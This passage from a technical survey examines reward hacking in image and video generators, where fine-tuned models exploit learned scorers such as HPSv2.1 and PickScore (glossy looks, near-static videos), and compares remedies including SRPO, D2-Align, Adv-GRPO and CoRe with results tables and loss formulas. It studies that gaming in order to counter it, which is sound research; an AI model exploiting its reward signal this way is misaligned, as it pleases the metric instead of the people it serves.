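The next table compares SRPO with Direct-Align, a training method from the same group, used here with the ordinary HPSv2.1 reward. The last two columns show how often annotators gave FLUX.1-dev's pictures the top rating.

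| Training | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.289 | 1.115 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 1.223 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 1.118 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

This is some of the strongest evidence for any remedy in this section, because people judged the pictures, and the two trained models differ mainly in the reward. HPSv2.1 and ImageReward scores barely reflected the improvement, and both were highest for the model that people rated lowest.

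SRPO depends on words that the scorer has learned. It worked best with "painting", which is common in HPSv2's training prompts. "Cyberpunk" is rarer there, and training on it left grid-like artifacts. The subtraction can also cancel much of the score for the prompt's content, since both copies of the prompt contain it. GenEval fell only slightly, from 0.678 to 0.665, but SRPO's training run was short.

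Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered HPS's score for a glossy picture. Their method, D2-Align, replaces such hand-picked words with a learned vector b. For a prompt whose text vector is e, it computes

e₊ = normalize( e + b )

e₋ = normalize( e − b )

ẽ = e₋ + ω( e₊ − e₋ )

and scores the picture against ẽ instead of e. Here "normalize" rescales a vector to length 1, and ω is 1.5. Leaving out the rescaling, ẽ is e + (2ω − 1)b = e + 2b, so the corrected score is roughly

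f(x) · e + 2 f(x) · b

The second term corrects for the picture's look. Suppose a glossy picture scores 0.36 under HPS and a natural one 0.33, and that f(x) · b is −0.02 for the glossy picture and 0.01 for the natural one. The corrected scores are 0.32 and 0.35, so the natural picture now ranks higher. Unlike plain subtraction, this keeps the whole original score, including its measure of how well the picture matches the prompt.

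To learn b, the researchers freeze the generator and adjust b for 3,000 steps to raise the corrected score of the generator's pictures. They then freeze b and train the generator for 20 steps.

The program receives no labels showing which pictures are glossy. Because b is the same for every prompt, it should come to point towards whatever the base model's pictures have in common. If so, D2-Align works partly as an anchor to the base model, lowering the score for gloss that training would add without creating an incentive to remove gloss that the base model already had.

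D2-Align raised HPS from 0.310 to 0.343, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.367, so milder optimization could explain some of D2-Align's advantage. But Flow-GRPO with the mixed HPS and CLIP reward also ended at 0.343, and its style coverage was 0.133, compared with 0.253 for D2-Align. The two methods train differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction. When only the reward was changed, the learned vector did better than both hand-picked words and no correction.

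In a blind test on 100 prompts, 20 evaluators chose the best of five pictures, each from a different model. They chose D2-Align's picture 48.2% of the time overall, where chance would give 20%. When they judged natural colours, the criterion closest to gloss, they chose it 29.0% of the time.

### Retraining the scorer on new pictures

Except when PG-OT drops a scorer, all these corrected scores stay fixed once the generator starts training on them, so they can have weaknesses of their own. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) makes a fixed scorer harder to exploit by flattening it, so that small changes to the picture or to the scorer's parameters affect the score less. Ordinary training on HPSv2.1 lowered other scores, while training on the flattened version raised them all. Flattening resembles AugCLIP's averaging over altered copies, and it too leaves visible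 biases, such as giving higher scores to strong colours, largely unchanged.

A scorer that keeps learning can correct mistakes that appear only during training. *AdaNAT* (2024) and *AdaGen* (2026) train a reward model alongside the generator to tell real pictures from generated ones, much like a GAN's discriminator. AdvFD does something similar with an encoder.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, start instead from an existing preference model, PickScore. Their method, Adv-GRPO, compares PickScore's average score for the generator's pictures with its average for high-quality reference pictures. If the generator's average is higher, they take this as a sign of hacking and retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to score the references above the generated pictures. They made eight references per prompt with Qwen-Image, another generator.

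People preferred the resulting pictures to those from ordinary Flow-GRPO training on PickScore in 70.0% of comparisons. The votes are independent of the score, but part of the gain may come from imitating Qwen-Image, because ordinary Flow-GRPO had no access to the references. Retraining also didn't remove all of PickScore's bias. The researchers found that training on PickScore still improved aesthetics at the expense of image quality, compared with the original Stable Diffusion 3.

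They then replaced PickScore with a small classifier on top of DINOv2, trained to separate references from generated pictures. It scores the whole picture and randomly chosen patches. On aesthetics, people preferred the pictures produced with this reward to the base model's 72.4% of the time. DINOv2 similarity to the references is weaker evidence, because the reward used the same encoder.

A text recogniser can't learn from references in this way. For legible text, Mao and colleagues instead use another combined reward, the average of the recogniser's score and the picture's CLIP similarity to a reference.

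### What keeps a new scorer from being exploited

Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRe* that retraining isn't enough by itself with the video generator Wan2.1. Their scorer rates the generator's unfinished, noisy videos directly. With a fixed scorer, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 steps, while a measure of motion fell from 68.1 to 27.8. Halfway through, the scorer already rated generated videos above real ones.

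They then updated the scorer on the generator's latest videos, but trained the generator towards an absolute score. The videos improved at first and then nearly stopped moving. A scorer trained only to separate real from generated videos can rely on differences that nobody would notice, so removing them doesn't necessarily make the videos better.

CoRe therefore also shows the scorer real videos with a known fault, such as unsteady motion. For a good real video, a bad real video and a generated one, with scores s_good, s_bad and s_gen, the scorer's loss is

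log( 1 + exp(s_gen − s_good) ) + ½ log( 1 + exp(s_bad − s_good) )

Each term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss for preferring the good real video. The second term trains the scorer to detect a difference in quality unrelated to whether a video is real or generated.

The generator's main loss is

max( 0, s_good − s_gen )

so it gets no credit for scoring higher than the matching real video. Two further terms keep the generated videos' features close to those of good real ones and continue the generator's ordinary training on real data. The scorer takes ten training steps for each of the generator's.

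| Training | Step | Motion | Image quality | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Updated scorer, absolute target | 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| Updated scorer, absolute target | 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
| CoRe | 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 84.1 |

These scores come from VBench, which was not part of the reward. CoRe's average is only slightly better than the simpler method's at step 300, so its main benefit is probably stability. Image quality still fell below the base model's, and Su and colleagues don't report human votes for these runs. The comparison ends at 600 steps for CoRe, so it is unclear whether CoRe only delays the collapse.

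CoRe, Adv-GRPO and the first stage of PG-OT all use reference pictures or videos to detect when a score has become too high. This limits how far a generator can exploit a scorer's errors, but it also makes the result depend on the quality of those references. If every reference has the same waxy skin, a generator can produce waxy skin too without losing reward. Updating the scorer won't reveal this fault unless someone supplies better references or new human judgements.
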